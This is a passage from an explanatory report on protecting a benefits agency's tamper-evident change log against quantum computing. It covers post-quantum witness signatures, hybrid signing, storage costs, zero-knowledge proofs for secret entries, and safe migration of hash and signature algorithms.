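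The benefits agency should therefore have its witnesses sign the current root with a post-quantum method as soon as possible. One such signature covers every earlier entry, but it helps only if the history is still genuine when the witnesses sign. The newer text of *tlog cosignature* recommends ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard, for new witnesses.

Researchers have had less time to test the new method. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Schneier says the NSA's advice surprised him because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. The agency can hedge by requiring a signature from both the old and new methods and rejecting a root unless both are valid. OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) describes a log that signs its roots with both methods.

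Post-quantum signatures are much larger than conventional ones, and Transparency.dev's *Simplicity through Transparency* warns of rising storage and traffic costs. Those costs are serious for a huge public log. In the benefits system, however, seven 2,420-byte ML-DSA signatures on a root every ten minutes add up to about 890 megabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

For secret entries, Frankle and colleagues chose zero-knowledge proofs that hide the underlying data even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, so a new discovery should not expose the contents of old proofs. The guarantee that nobody can prove a false statement is weaker, and in the software they used it depends on elliptic curves. An agency that could break those curves might forge a proof that a list full of opposition parties contained none. Auditors should therefore open and read a random sample of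 secret entries.

Hash functions may also weaken during the decades that a state keeps its records. Reilly proposes a bridging record that joins the last root under the old function to the start of a new log under the new one, but the old entries would still depend on the old function. It would be safer to rehash every old entry with the new function while the old one is still sound, which is easy for a log with a few hundred entries a year. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) sets out several patterns for moving existing logs to post-quantum protection.

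Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that readiness is now measured more by the ability to change algorithms than by faith in any one of them. In a change log, an attacker could exploit this ability by telling the servers to accept a signature method that is easy to forge. A change of algorithm should therefore go through the same approvals, witnesses and month-long wait as a new list of witnesses, and the agency should prepare a replacement algorithm before it needs one.
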